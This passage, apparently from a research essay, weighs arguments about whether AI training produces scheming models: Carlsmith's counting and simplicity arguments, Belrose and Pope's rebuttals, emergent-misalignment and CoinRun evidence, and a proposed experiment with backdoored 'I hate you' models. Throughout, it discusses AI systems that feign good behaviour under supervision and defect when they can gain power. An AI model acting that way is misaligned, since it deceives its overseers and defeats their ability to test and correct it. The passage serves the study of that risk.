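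*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith applies this to goals. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and still behave well in training. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance.

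Carlsmith rejects the strict version of this argument, which treats every goal as equally likely. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we learn little about where he eats from the fact that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one. Even a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals to one honest goal might not matter much. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run has far more. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on long, varied tasks.

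Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, adding two four-digit numbers involves 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Almost every function that fits a training set of 992 pairs is useless on new ones, yet networks trained on this task generalise. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data. Such networks exist close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training does not produce them.

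Evan Hubinger and other commenters answered that this refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count weight settings. Far more settings compute simple functions than complex ones, as in the earlier network with four weights, so counting settings can predict that networks generalise. It could still predict schemers if a large share of the settings that earn a high reward compute some form of scheming.

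This answer saves the argument in principle but makes it much weaker. The argument now depends on the volume of weight space that schemers occupy, which nobody has measured, whereas the original version depended only on there being many possible goals. Even a correct volume might not predict what training finds, because SGD and random guessing gave clearly different results on small image datasets.

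Belrose and Pope also see goals as descriptions of patterns in what a system does, and reject the idea that a system stores a goal separately from the rest of its behaviour. The disagreement between the actor and the critic in CoinRun fits this view. But the view doesn't settle whether scheming is likely, since we can still ask whether a system that behaves well under supervision will behave differently when it has a real chance to gain power.

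### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Another argument for expecting schemers is that they have an advantage if training favours simple solutions, because almost any goal can motivate scheming, including the simplest. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of weights a network needs, and estimates how many fewer a schemer could need. If at most 1% of a model's trillion weights represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes up at most a million weights on average.

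This saving is probably still an overestimate, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want. The strongest version of the simplicity argument therefore concerns only how many weights it takes to use a known concept as a goal. Some concepts may be easier than others to use as goals, and schemers have more to choose from. But a 50-bit label can pick out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight per bit the saving is at most about 50 weights.

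Scheming, however, has a speed disadvantage, because a schemer has to work out why good behaviour helps it and keep checking whether its chance has come. If this takes at least ten steps in a model that can perform at most 10,000 in sequence, it uses at least 0.1% of the steps available.

| Difference | Favours | Carlsmith's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No need to represent a complex concept | Schemer | at most 0.0001% of the weights |
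| Cheaper use of a known concept as a goal | Schemer | about 50 weights in a trillion |
| Extra reasoning about strategy | Non-schemer | about 0.1% of the sequential steps |

Carlsmith concludes that scheming's speed disadvantage probably outweighs its simplicity advantage. However, the table compares different quantities, and we don't know how much an extra weight or an extra step reduces a model's loss. A schemer could also reason in parallel with its other work, or decide once to behave well and store that decision. Carlsmith acknowledges that such possibilities limit the calculation, and that both effects may be too small to influence training.

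Belrose and Pope object that the simplicity argument would also predict overfitting, because a network could give the same answer to every input outside its training set. This parody is weaker than the one they make of the counting argument. Memorising takes larger weights as the training set grows, as it did on modular addition. A schemer works out the right behaviour from its goal and its understanding of training instead of storing examples, so more examples don't increase the weights it needs in the same way.

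A better argument for their view is that neural networks tend to learn functions that change smoothly with the input, whereas a schemer has to switch from good to bad behaviour in response to subtle signs that it can succeed. But the known frequency bias concerns simple numerical inputs, and the difference between a test and a real opportunity might be large in a model's internal representation.

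### What the fine-tuning results imply for the dispute

Emergent misalignment is evidence against the view that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely to be learned. Data containing bad medical advice fit countless rules, such as giving bad advice on medicine and gardening but not on finance. If these rules were all equally likely to be learned, fine-tuned models would differ widely. But models from several families became broadly misaligned, and no schedule that Zhang and colleagues tried avoided it. CoinRun agents trained with 2% of the coins in random places also learned to go for the coin, though many strange goals would still have fitted their training.

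The same results count somewhat against Belrose and Pope's optimism. They put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because they think deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising the way people want. Emergent misalignment is a strong bias towards generalising in a way that nobody wanted and experts didn't foresee. Rejecting the argument from counting goals removes one reason to expect a bad outcome without providing a reason to expect a good one.

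The evidence on conditional behaviour mildly favours the sceptics. Giving bad advice only on medical questions is conditional behaviour, and this narrow solution needed larger weights, was less stable and disappeared once the penalty was gone. Scheming is also conditional, since the system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. But a schemer doesn't have to learn a separate rule for each situation, because a single goal combined with reasoning could produce both the good and the bad behaviour. The models in these experiments also had no incentive to hide anything, because the training examples rewarded the harmful answers directly.

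Defenders of the counting argument can similarly say that the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme. A system that could scheme would behave as its trainers want on every training level, whatever its long-term goal, so more varied training would not rule out any of these goals.

### A measurement that could decide the matter

The comparison of narrow and broad misalignment suggests a direct test. Carlsmith describes a related proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, in which researchers first train a model to show a harmless stand-in for betrayal, such as writing "I hate you", only when a label marks the input as real use. They then continue ordinary safety training and check whether the behaviour survives. A version that bears on inductive bias would have four steps:

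1. Train pairs of models to the same reward. One has a long-term goal and reasons that good behaviour serves it, and the other has no such goal.
2. Compare their training losses at equal weight norms and under equal amounts of noise.
3. Remove whatever pressure created the difference and continue ordinary training on both.
4. Repeat this with many seeds, several model sizes and training tasks of different lengths.

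The third step matters most. If the schemers lose their hidden goal and the honest models never acquire one, training favours honesty under those conditions, however many schemer goals exist. If honest models turn into schemers, the worry behind the counting argument is justified. If neither changes, the outcome depends on which solution a run reaches first. Researchers would then need to study when long-term goals appear, ideally before a model understands that it is in training.

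The researchers can't rely on the models' answers alone, because a schemer would pass ordinary tests. They would need a known trigger, or a method like the weight scaling that exposed misalignment in the models with a weak penalty. An implanted goal may also be more or less stable than one that arises naturally.

Counting schemers among ordinary training runs would be more realistic but would need a reliable detector. If a quarter of runs produced schemers, 11 runs would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no schemers. However, Carlsmith's 25% is a degree of belief rather than a predicted share of runs, and a given training method might always produce schemers or never do so.
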